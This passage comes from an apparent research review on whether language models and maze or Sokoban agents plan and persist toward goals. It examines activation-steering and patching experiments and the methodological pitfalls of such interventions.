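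The researchers then edited the activations at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit" (quoted in *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026). When they injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model tended to end the line on "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The same edit at other tokens had no effect.

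They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Few of these lines would have ended that way by chance. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model originally wrote a line ending in "night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." They reported no comparable count across poems for suppression. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

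### Losing a word and changing the plan

Suppressing "rabbit" removes one way of reaching the target, a rhyme with "grab it", but doesn't change the target. So few English words fit that the model would be unlikely to find one by accident. Ending on "habit" is therefore plasticity. The words before the rhyme also change, from "like a starving", which suits an animal, to "a powerful", which suits a habit.

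Injecting "green" changes the plan rather than disturbing it, so the loss of the rhyme is not a failure of persistence. The experiment tests whether the rest of the line follows the new ending. A meadow is a sensible way to arrive at "green", so the edit seems to have affected more than the choice of the last word. An edit that reorganises the line is more like a change of purpose than like the twitch from a stimulated motor cortex, which would be the better comparison if the edit had only forced out the word "green".

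Some of the injected lines are less impressive. After "There once was a bot named Claude," the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", but almost any adjective would have fit as well as "green".

A model could pass either test and fail the other. If "rabbit" were removed at the last moment, a model that hadn't planned its rhyme could still use the next available one. Another model might build its line toward a planned word but have no alternative rhyme if that word were removed.

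The injection result is also evidence against one kind of error control. If the model checked whether its planned word rhymed with the first line, it would detect "green" as an error and would be expected to replace it, but it usually didn't. The steering may have been too strong for such a check to correct, but this is hard to assess because the researchers didn't report steering strengths, as Jacopin notes in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026).

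### Whether a line leads up to its rhyme

A few selected lines can't show how often the words before a rhyme prepare for it, so Maar and colleagues devised a measure and applied it to 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They take a finished couplet, delete the first line and the last word of the second, and ask the model to fill in the missing word. For example, they check whether a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" writes "trick" or another word with that sound. If the model produces the couplet's rhyme sound more often for these lines than for lines written to other rhymes, the wording must make that sound more likely. All 23 models did so.

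The researchers then changed the rhyme by steering. They averaged the activations for first lines ending in one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Gemma2 9B had followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". When the researchers deleted the last words of steered lines, the models completed the lines with the new sound about as often as they completed unsteered lines with the original sound.

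This is good evidence that the words leading up to the rhyme follow the changed plan, but not that they do so from early in the line. One steered line ended in "sun and rain". "Rain" is easy to guess after "sun and", so the model would have needed to start preparing for it only two words before the end. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads accounted for most of the steering effect in the four couplets the researchers examined closely, and these heads usually influenced the output only toward the end of the line.

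Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write both that word and a context that suits that word. They tested five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At the end of a couplet's first line, they reversed the features for its rhyme sound and amplified those for a different sound. The two largest models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a respectable rate given that even the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed only about 60% of the time without steering.

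The researchers also measured how soon each steered line diverged from the original. Ordinary random sampling also makes lines diverge, so they used it as a baseline. In the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, steering changed the words before the rhyme no more than sampling did. In the models with 8 and 14 billion, steering changed those words more than sampling did, even when the steered model always chose its most likely token.

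Steering changed the wording of the lines, but the changes didn't make the new rhyme noticeably easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines, then had the model finish each one while they steered it toward the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and turned the steering off, so even a slight hint of the rhyme in the wording could show up. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on and tested whether the wording added to its effect. Wording that only weakly prepares for the rhyme could have a detectable effect in the first test but not in the second.

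Models prepare more clearly for a planned word when it is only a short distance ahead. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The largest of the five Qwen3 models chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made "an" less likely. Hanna and Ameisen also amplified features for particular words while the models continued ordinary stories. With "night" amplified, a story about a girl who saw a cat continued with "in the night", where the word fits naturally. But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the steered outputs contained the word, made sense and had wording adapted to it.

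### The line break in small models

Jacopin tested whether the line break plays the same role in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In the first experiment, the prompts were poems that stopped just before the final rhyme. Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme and injected a feature for a different one, intervening at a single token each time. This had a detectable effect in 247 of 444 combinations of prompt and injected rhyme. The effect was always greatest at the last token of the prompt, and intervening at the line breaks had no effect.

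An edit at the last token may only raise the injected word's score as the next output, so it is not evidence of planning. An earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), presented the same pattern as a replication of Anthropic's planning site. In a corrected version, the effective site is the last token of the prompt, not the line break.

A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin also ended the prompts at the line break and had the models write the whole last line, producing 8,640 lines, including unsteered ones for comparison. With "around" injected at the line break, Gemma 2 2B began 703 of 720 lines with that word, and without steering it never did. The injection triggered the word immediately but didn't change the rhyme. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about",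 as the poem required.

The measured effect of steering on rhyme depends on which lines are counted. With steering, the number of lines that ended in the same rhyme group as "around" rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. Some of those lines ended on "around" itself, and without them the rise was from 17 to 23, which could easily be chance. When Jacopin excluded every line that contained the injected word, the count was 17 without steering and 0 with it. Jacopin concludes that steering removes the changes of rhyme that the model would have made by itself. That conclusion is too strong, because only 17 steered lines lacked the word, and at the unsteered rate we would expect fewer than one of them to end in that rhyme group.

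All of these edits depended on the features Jacopin had found, which might have been the wrong ones. The last experiment avoided this problem by patching. It used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which had a different rhyme in each poem. Jacopin copied all the activations at the line break, in every layer, from one poem to the other. The new line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the patch (p = 0.12). Jacopin ran this test only on Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B rarely rhymed on the prompts the test required.

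So the line break does not determine the rhyme in this model, whichever tool one uses. But the patch left the last word of the third line untouched, and the model could still attend to it. The experiment shows that the rhyme is not stored at the line break, but the model could still be planning it.

### Size, tool and site

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two sites directly in 14 models. They used pairs of first lines that differed in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and patched activations from one line into the other. When they patched activations from the "fear" line into the "fright" line, a second line that began "and hoped that" continued "someone would appear". The table shows how often the second line took the other rhyme when they patched every layer at one token.

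| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Each figure is based on 100 lines from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is far too large to be noise.

Jacopin's null result at the line break is therefore typical of open models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Size may partly explain this, since only the largest Gemma 3 model used the line break. But size can't fully explain it, because Maar and colleagues changed the rhyme by intervening at the line break in Gemma2 9B, which is much smaller than the Llama and Qwen models in which this failed. How each family was built or trained must also matter.

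Results at the two sites also support different conclusions. Patching the rhyme word is effectively the same as changing the last word of the first line to "fear". Any model that can rhyme should then rhyme with "fear", even if it doesn't choose its last word in advance. High figures in the middle column therefore show that the experimenters changed the target, but they are little evidence of planning. Success at the line break is better evidence because the line break has no sound of its own, so the model must have moved information about the rhyme there before needing it. Ma and Rui traced this transfer in Gemma-3-27B mainly to five attention heads, around layer 30 of 62.

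Even then, the model may have stored a sound rather than a word. When Maar and colleagues steered the models at the line break toward a particular word, "light" or "night", its probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. The 70% success rate with arbitrary words in Claude 3.5 Haiku is still the best evidence that a model had settled on a particular final word.

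Gemma3 27B, too, still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to the line break. It also rhymed well when they blocked attention to the rhyme word instead, and its rhyming got much worse only when they blocked both. Someone who had tried only one of these edits might have mistaken the result for persistence toward a goal, but the model still rhymed after either edit alone because it had a second copy of the information.

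Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of tool. Anthropic's researchers found their features by tracing backward from the word "rabbit". Jacopin chose features by the words they directly promote, which favours features that act on the next token. Tools that only read activations can instead overstate planning. Ma and Rui trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and these worked well in the largest Qwen and Llama models. Yet patching those same activations had almost no effect on the rhyme, so the models weren't using the information the classifiers had found.

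The same caution applies to newer and larger models. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a method that translates activations into ordinary text. For Claude Opus 4.6 and the couplet about the carrot, the method produced a description of a plan to end on "rabbit". According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description to test whether the model used the information it described, since a description could be accurate even if that information played no part in the writing.

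### An error signal or a ranked list

Suppose a model scores possible endings at the line break and plans for the highest-scoring one. The table shows how this model would respond to the two interventions.

| Edit | Rabbit | Habit | Green | Planned ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 0 | rabbit |
| Subtract 3 from "rabbit" | 2 | 4 | 0 | habit |
| Add 8 to "green" | 5 | 4 | 8 | green |

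This reproduces both of Anthropic's main results without the model ever detecting an error. The requirement to rhyme has already given "rabbit" and "habit" high scores, so the model only has to pick the word with the highest score.

The wording of the line can also adapt to the planned ending without an error signal. If the planned ending raises the scores of words that usually come before it, replacing "rabbit" with "habit" will shift the higher scores from "like a" to other words.

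The evidence from Claude fits a ranked list quite well. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for "habit" were already active before anyone suppressed "rabbit", so the model didn't have to search for a replacement. The description decoded from Opus 4.6 also included "habit" as a fallback. This resembles the toy agent's spare copy, except that "habit" produces a different line. A ranked list can therefore provide real plasticity without correcting errors, which puts it in the same category as the snake's strike in the 1943 classification.

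The best candidate for recovery in these experiments is the line about the beach, which reached the original rhyme even though the injected "around" spoiled its opening. With steering, 188 of 720 lines reached the original rhyme, compared with 220 without it, so the disturbance had a fairly small effect. But the word to be rhymed was still in the prompt, and nothing had interfered with it. A model that looks up the rhyme only when it needs one would do just as well, regardless of how the line began.

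Hanna and Ameisen found a mechanism like this in the larger Qwen3 models. Near the end of the second line, certain features become active and direct attention to the end of the first line, which brings the rhyme sound forward. Suppressing these features mostly stopped the models from rhyming. Amplifying them early in the line made the rhyme come more than two words too soon in all but the smallest model, and the models sometimes went on rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

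That looks a bit like the needless corrections a controller makes when its error signal is false. The features could be a crude sign that a rhyme is due. But an error signal would have to switch off once the model had written a rhyme, and the experiment can't show whether these features do, because the experimenters held them on. Hanna and Ameisen identified the features by looking for ones that tend to fire two to four tokens before a line break, so they seem more like a timer than a comparison between two sounds.

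Jacopin's earlier paper argues more generally that small models commit early to a choice and that no later layer reverses it, even when it is wrong. It reports that a weak push away from a fact, such as the capital of France, disappears within a layer or two. Pushes on the rhyme had effects roughly proportional to their strength, with no sign of a threshold below which the model cancelled them. The paper used different tools and measurements for facts and rhymes, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it does not support the idea that a mechanism protects the rhyme.

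The timing of Anthropic's suppression experiment also meant that the model didn't need an error signal. The researchers suppressed "rabbit" before the model began the line, when it could still write toward any ending. If they had waited until the model had written "His hunger was like a starving", switching to the next candidate, "habit", would have produced "a starving habit", which rhymes but makes little sense. To end the line with a rhyme that made sense, the model would have had to detect that its planned ending no longer worked and add words that led to a different one.

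## Changing goals and plans in maze and puzzle agents

Persistence is easier to test in mazes and puzzles than in poems. The target is a place, so a program can check whether the agent has reached it and count the steps remaining. An experimenter can list the possible routes in advance and see which one the agent takes. Each move also changes what the agent observes next, which creates a feedback loop through the environment.

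### A maze network with two targets

In an early example from 2023, Mini and colleagues edited a network that other researchers had trained in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the corner. In mazes with a fork where it had to choose between them, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, were enough to predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy. An experimenter who assumed that cheese was the only target would have counted every trip to the corner as a failure.

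The network has 128 grid-shaped channels about halfway through, and 11 of them track the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's position and a little other information.

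Mini and colleagues made their single-activation edit in one of these channels, at the position matching the part of the maze where they wanted the network to go. They measured its effect by the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to a square. This averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a path of ten moves, a mean of 0.647 gives only a 1.3% chance of making all ten without a mistake, and 0.695 gives 2.6%. The network can still reach the square after a wrong move, so its chance of getting there is higher. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it.

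These edits seem to have changed where the network located the cheese but not how it pursued the cheese. In one example, activations copied from a maze with the cheese far from the corner made the network ignore the cheese, as it often does when the cheese really is that far away. The results are good evidence that the network represents the position of a target.

### How the Sokoban agent revises a plan

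Unlike these mazes, Sokoban levels often have more than one route. Bush and colleagues read the agent's plan with probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. One probe uses the 32 numbers at a square to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does. Another predicts which way the agent will next push a box off the square. Probes that received only the board did far worse, so the network must have computed much of this information. Together, the predictions usually trace connected paths from the boxes to the marked squares.

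The network runs its three layers three times before each move, and the plan changes during these runs. Paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares until they meet. Bush and colleagues built levels where the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent solved at least half of the levels with a two-square corridor without waiting. For corridors of 10 and 14 squares, it had to stand still first, for two and three moves respectively. A plan growing back from the far end apparently needs that long to reach the entrance.

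The agent can also gain time to plan without being held still. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a network of the same design often walks in a circle early in a level, even though every step reduces its reward. They scored the plan by how well a probe could predict upcoming box pushes from the network's activations. The score was 51 out of 100 at the start of a circle, compared with 68 at the same point in other episodes, and it rose faster during circles than outside them. Making the agent stand still for six moves at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The network seems to delay pushing while its plan is poor. This could reflect a crude error signal or a response to something that goes with a poor plan, such as a difficult layout.

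In their later paper on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues worked out how this network abandons a bad path. Each path channel stands for one direction, and a high value at a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The weights spread high values from square to square, which extends the path. When the path runs into a wall, the same weights carry the wall's negative value back along it. This weakens the path until another branch becomes stronger and suppresses it.

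The negative values are close to an error signal because they reflect a mismatch between the plan and the board and help correct it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this mechanism in one level by making the negative values near a wall positive, and the network planned a path straight through the wall. They then made the same change in 512 levels, at places where a planned step had weakened sharply next to a negative square. The change prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in channels for the next few moves. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels.

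This is as good an example of internal error correction as any in these experiments, but the error is a blocked path rather than a box that is off its target. The target has a separate role as the starting point of the backward path.

The agent doesn't always improve a plan that already works. When Bush and colleagues opened a shorter route by removing a wall, the agent sometimes switched to it and sometimes kept the longer one. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete. This is compatible with control by error, since a path that already connects a box to a marked square leaves no error to correct.

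### Editing the plan

Besides the levels with a short and a long path for the agent, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which three boxes are next to marked squares and the fourth can take a short or a long route. In these levels, they added the pattern for "no box will leave this square" along the short route and steered the box toward the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level with the box taking the long route.

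| Layer edited | Agent's path | Agent's path, random patterns | Box's route | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The most convincing result is the 80.6% success rate for the box's route in the third layer, although it isn't the highest rate in the table. Random patterns hardly ever worked there, and their results varied by only about 5 points, compared with more than 30 for the agent's path.

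Bush and colleagues also tried the nudge without blocking the short route. Success fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. Much of the effect on the agent's path therefore came from blocking the short route, which makes the result look more like a detour and less like the agent following the nudge. They also varied the number of nudged squares from none to three. Nudging more squares helped when the edits were weak and hurt when they were strong, probably because strong edits push the activations too far from anything the network normally computes.

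Another of their experiments is closer to what one would expect from an agent with a goal. They used 200 levels with a corridor that the agent's first push would block, none of which it could solve without extra time. They added only the pattern for the agent stepping into the corridor entrance. This edit doesn't specify what to do with the box beside the entrance, so the agent had to work out that step itself. In the second layer, the edit had a high success rate, meaning that the agent pushed the box out of the way and solved the level. Adding the pattern for pushing the box aside did no better in that layer than adding random patterns. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between parts of its plan at about this point in the network.

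Taufeeque and colleagues changed a route differently, by starting the network with two paths to the same target, 7 and 13 squares long, almost complete in its memory. The agent took the longer path when both were two squares short of complete, but took the shorter path when the longer one was missing three squares and the shorter one two. The agent usually takes short paths because they tend to connect first, not because the network compares their lengths. The intervention changed the route without changing the target, but the experimenters had supplied nearly all of the route.

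### Editing a route and editing a goal

If an experimenter edits an agent's route, the agent shows persistence by still reaching the old target. If the experimenter edits the goal instead, the agent should go somewhere new from any starting point, and reaching the old target means the edit failed.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tried both kinds of edit on difficult Sokoban levels. They trained probes for the direction of a box, the direction of the agent, which box the agent would move next and which marked square it would fill next. They used each probe to edit the activations toward an alternative and checked whether the agent acted accordingly. In the "any of three" column, a case is a success if at least one of three alternatives worked. The last column shows the success rate expected if the three attempts were independent and each succeeded at the average rate.

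| What the edit changes | Average success | Any of three | Expected from independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 49.3% | 82.5% | 87% |
| Direction of the agent | 7.1% | 20.7% | 20% |
| Next box | 5.5% | 15.1% | 16% |
| Next marked square | 4.6% | 13.2% | 13% |

Edits to the agent's direction, which is clearly part of its route, failed almost as often as edits to the next marked square, so the table doesn't support the conclusion that the agent is flexible about its route but holds on to its target. The probe for the next marked square was also much less accurate than the one for box directions, so edits to that square may have missed the information that the network uses.

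The editing method can greatly affect how often an intervention works. When Taufeeque and colleagues later edited the path channels directly, they redirected the agent's own movement in 53.2% of cases, up from 20.7% with the probe. A more precisely targeted edit might also work more often.

The 2024 paper reports that edits to a box's direction seemed to fail mainly when the push would have left the box stuck against a wall. This would be interesting because an agent pursuing a goal should resist harmful changes more than harmless ones. The researchers introduced the "any of three" measure to allow for these cases. But if particular bad directions caused the failures, trying the other directions should succeed more often than independent attempts would, and the results don't show this. The evidence for selective resistance therefore has to come from watching the agent rather than from these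 success rates.

Even a successful edit to the next marked square would only change the order in which the network fills the squares or which box goes where. The goal would still be to fill all four. None of these Sokoban experiments changed which squares the network treats as marked. An experimenter could try, since Taufeeque and colleagues found eight channels that mostly represent the positions of the marked squares, and editing similar channels worked in the maze network. But the Sokoban network feeds the board into every layer again each time it runs, so the real positions could counteract the edit.

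### A language model on a grid

The 2026 study by Arghal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, as the agent. It received each grid as text, reasoned briefly and chose one move at a time. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal on 7 × 7 grids and 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. Walls had a larger effect. All of its moves were optimal in grids with no inner walls, compared with 66.6% in mazes without loops. Only one of the four moves in such a maze leads closer to the goal, so 66.6% corresponds to a chance-corrected persistence of about 0.55.

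Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, but a useless key did. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's suboptimal moves led toward it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and the key was on one of them, the model picked it up 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Like the corner in the cheese mazes, the key shows that an agent can be drawn to something other than the experimenter's intended target.

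They also trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began reasoning. It identified around 70% of the cells correctly. The walls were vague, but it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. They called the reconstructed grid a cognitive map and used it to check the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. The figure ranged from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% in grids with few walls.

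Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the mistakes come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is reasonable, since a controller with a false reading fails in the same way, but the percentages need a baseline. In open grids, two of the four moves often lead closer to the goal, so many bad moves would be right by accident on almost any wrong map. These percentages were highest in the grids with few walls. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, at about 87% against 82.5%, but we would expect the opposite if the decoded map were an accurate copy of what the model acted on.

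The classifier may have misread the activations. Arghal and colleagues point out that keeping only the most likely positions of the agent and the goal discards any uncertainty in the map. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions makes more moves count as correct, whether or not the model uses the map.

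### What an unchanged move can mean

Arghal and colleagues ran their patching experiment on pairs of 7 × 7 grids. No move was optimal in both grids of a pair, and the model chose an optimal move in each before patching. They tried patching the tokens for the whole grid, the tokens for the changed cells, and the tokens just before and just after the reasoning.

None of the 456 single-layer patches, which covered an early, a middle and a late layer, changed the move. Patching all layers changed it every time, as long as the patch covered the grid's tokens or the token just before the answer. Patching never changed the move in 144 control runs where both grids required the same move, so the patches weren't just disrupting the model.

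The move stayed the same in all 456 runs, so the true rate of change is probably below 1%. At least three explanations fit this result.

| Explanation | Effect of patching one layer | Effect of patching all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence through correction | later layers undo the patch | the patch also overwrites the layers that would undo it |
| Information stored in many layers | the other layers still carry the real position | no layer carries it any longer |
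| A patch too weak to act | the scores shift, but the same move stays ahead | the scores shift far enough for another move to win |

All three predict both results, so more runs of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them.

Correction seems the least likely of the three here. The real grid remained in the prompt, and many of the model's activations still reflected it. By the end of its reasoning, the model usually gave one move almost all the probability, so a patch could have lowered that probability substantially without changing the choice. The reported results would miss this because they record only whether the move changed. Patching every layer at the grid's tokens is close to replacing the grid in the prompt with the other one. Its success shows that the model uses the grid, but is little evidence of whether the model represents its goal separately.

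### An old goal by a new route

The ideal experiment would force the agent onto a worse plan, stop the intervention, and test whether the agent found a new route to the old target. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) came closest to this design. They report that when they stopped imposing a suboptimal plan on the Sokoban network, it formed a better one in most cases and followed it. However, they mention this result only briefly and give no success rate or comparison with chance.

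They also suggest a less interesting explanation. Their edits changed only the current square of the box, the agent or the target, so the rest of the network's memory could still hold the original plan. The better plan might be partly the old one restored from that memory, as with the toy agent's spare copy. If the network instead rebuilt its plan from the board, the recovery would count as control by error in the classical sense, like a homing torpedo's return to its course.

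Bush and colleagues provide the strongest quantitative evidence of an agent reaching an old target by a new route. They blocked the short path throughout the level, so the agent couldn't return to its first plan. But they also supplied the start of the new path, and most of their results don't show whether an error signal was involved. The path-channel experiments identify something like an error signal, and falsifying it has the predicted effect. Together, the Sokoban results satisfy the cybernetic criterion reasonably well for planning, though no single experiment traces the whole sequence from an edit, through a measured error, to the old target.

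The cheese experiments support a represented target instead, because changing the target's apparent position changes where the network goes. The decoded maps are weaker evidence for a represented target, since nobody has shown that editing them redirects the language model. Nor has anyone tested whether a language-model agent finds a new route to the same goal after an internal edit. Arghal and colleagues examined only the next move after each patch, so the model had no opportunity to recover. Their grids with fewer walls contain alternative routes, so the same model could take a detour if it kept moving after the patch ended.

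## Designing an intervention that can tell the explanations apart

Editing a network's activations is more like interfering with a rat's brain than blocking a corridor in its maze. The edit can put the network in a state that no input would ever produce, and whether the network then returns to its target may have little to do with how it normally works.

### States that no input produces

Experimenters can easily create such states by accident, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1, with the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that some patch of this kind will leave the normal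 region unless the region is a box lined up with the axes. They also tested three common methods on real models, and all three moved activations away from their normal distribution.

This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it matters when the edit activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that normal inputs leave inactive. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a small network answers A if any of three hidden units is active, and B otherwise. Normal A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no normal input activates the third. When the researchers added the average difference between A inputs and B inputs to a B input, the network gave the intended answer, A, but only because the third unit had become active.

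An edit can also have a delayed effect. In a longer version of the example, the edited network keeps answering A until a signal from the context passes 0.75, then switches to a third answer, C. Without the edit, the signal would not cause this switch below 1. So if an edit seems to do nothing, the network hasn't necessarily corrected it, because the effect may appear later, when the context has changed.

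### The dispute over dormant pathways

The risk is greatest when experimenters search for the direction to edit. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain why with a network that copies its input. An input of 1 gives the hidden activations (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). The output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number varies but doesn't affect the output, the second could affect it but is always 0, and the third alone determines the output.

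Now suppose an experimenter patches from the second input into the first, but only along the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally. This adds 2 to each of them and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had patched the third number. The patch uses variation in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the second, which does affect the output but is normally dormant.

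Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They trained a single direction in one MLP layer to carry information about the order of the names, and measured how much each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the other name.

| What they patched | Share of the lead removed |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% |
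| The trained direction, without the part that the layer's output weights ignore | 13.5% |

They call this an interpretability illusion. It didn't affect every direction they trained. One direction in the residual stream cut the lead by 140.7%, and still cut it by 127.5% after a similar removal.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They applied the removal test to the third number in the copying network, which everyone accepts as genuine. Patching it gives an output of 5, but after the removal the output is only 1.8, so 80% of the effect disappears. A direction that the network really uses therefore fails the test. They also note that the trained MLP directions changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

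Wu and colleagues are right that the removal test isn't enough to expose a false direction. But their objection doesn't explain the other oddity in the table, that a part has a much larger effect than the whole. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. By that rule, the rest of the MLP layer would need an opposing effect of about 55 points. In normal operation the two parts change together and their effects nearly cancel, but the patch changes one without the other.

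Their experiments suggest that the training method causes most of the excess. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to make the new answer as likely as possible moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole state did. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole input. An experimenter should therefore compare any trained edit with a patch of the whole state at the same place, which involves no training.

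In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test how well experimenters can detect them. On a task about "he" and "she", two common measures of an edit's distance from normal activations rated a success through a planted pathway farther from normal than a genuine one only 21–46% of the time, which is worse than guessing. When the planted pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, directions trained on the altered models depended mainly on those pathways for 81–100% of their successes.

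In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on units outside their normal range. This is somewhat reassuring, but the same check caught at most 2.6% of planted cases where every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal, so hidden pathways of that kind could be common and go unnoticed.

### Derailed or just broken

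A cruder problem is that steering can damage a model's ability to write. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, from double spacing to impersonating Marie Curie. The answers averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 when a prompt asked for the behaviour. Relevance averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. As the steering got stronger, the intended behaviour first increased and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

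In a recovery experiment, the intervention should make the model's output less relevant to the question without making it less coherent. A model that can't write a sensible sentence can't return to the question, whatever its goals.

A gentler edit follows the shape of the normal activations. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's activations for the days of the week lie on a ring. When they moved an activation in a straight line from one day to another, it crossed the middle of the ring, and the model's probabilities jumped between days that aren't neighbours. When they moved it around the ring, the probabilities passed through the days in order.

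However, a perfectly natural activation is one that some other input would have produced, so inserting it gives the network false information, and a controller with false information should go wrong. The best edit for testing persistence therefore changes the network's next action or plan, keeps its activations close to normal, and doesn't alter its representations of the target and the current state. Showing that an edit meets these conditions takes some work.

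### Before the first run

The experimenter should write down the target, the routes that count as different and the time limit before looking at any results. Otherwise the experimenter may choose as the target wherever the network happened to end up. Suppose a maze has five dead ends and an agent wanders into one of them at random in each of 20 runs. The most visited dead end will account for about 6.4 runs on average, or 32%. If the experimenter then names it as the target and uses a baseline of 20%, the corrected score is 0.15, even though the agent has no target. The experimenter can use Powers's test to find a candidate target, but should confirm it on new runs.

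The time limit also needs thought. Arghal and colleagues stopped each run of their grid-world agent after 1.5 times the length of the shortest path, to filter out runs where it was stuck going back and forth. That is sensible for measuring ordinary performance, but after an intervention it could count an agent that recovers as a failure. Suppose an agent is 10 squares from the goal and has 15 moves. If the edit sends it three squares the wrong way, it will need 16 moves in total, even if it turns round immediately and makes no further mistakes.

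### Showing that the edit did something

Experimenters can't claim that a network recovered from an edit without evidence that the edit disturbed it. They should report how often the edit changed the next move or sentence, and how far it shifted the scores behind that choice. Evidence of a disturbance rules out the explanation that the edit was too weak, which remained open for the 456 single-layer patches in the grid world. If experimenters keep only the runs that went off course, the baseline has to start from the same off-course positions.

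Varying the strength of the edit helps to distinguish recovery from resistance. If a network only tolerates small disturbances, like the toy agent that still goes left at (2.5, 1.5), weak edits will have no effect and strong ones will change the outcome permanently. The error-correcting basins described by Finlayson and colleagues should produce a similar pattern. A network that pursues its target can instead go visibly off course and then return.

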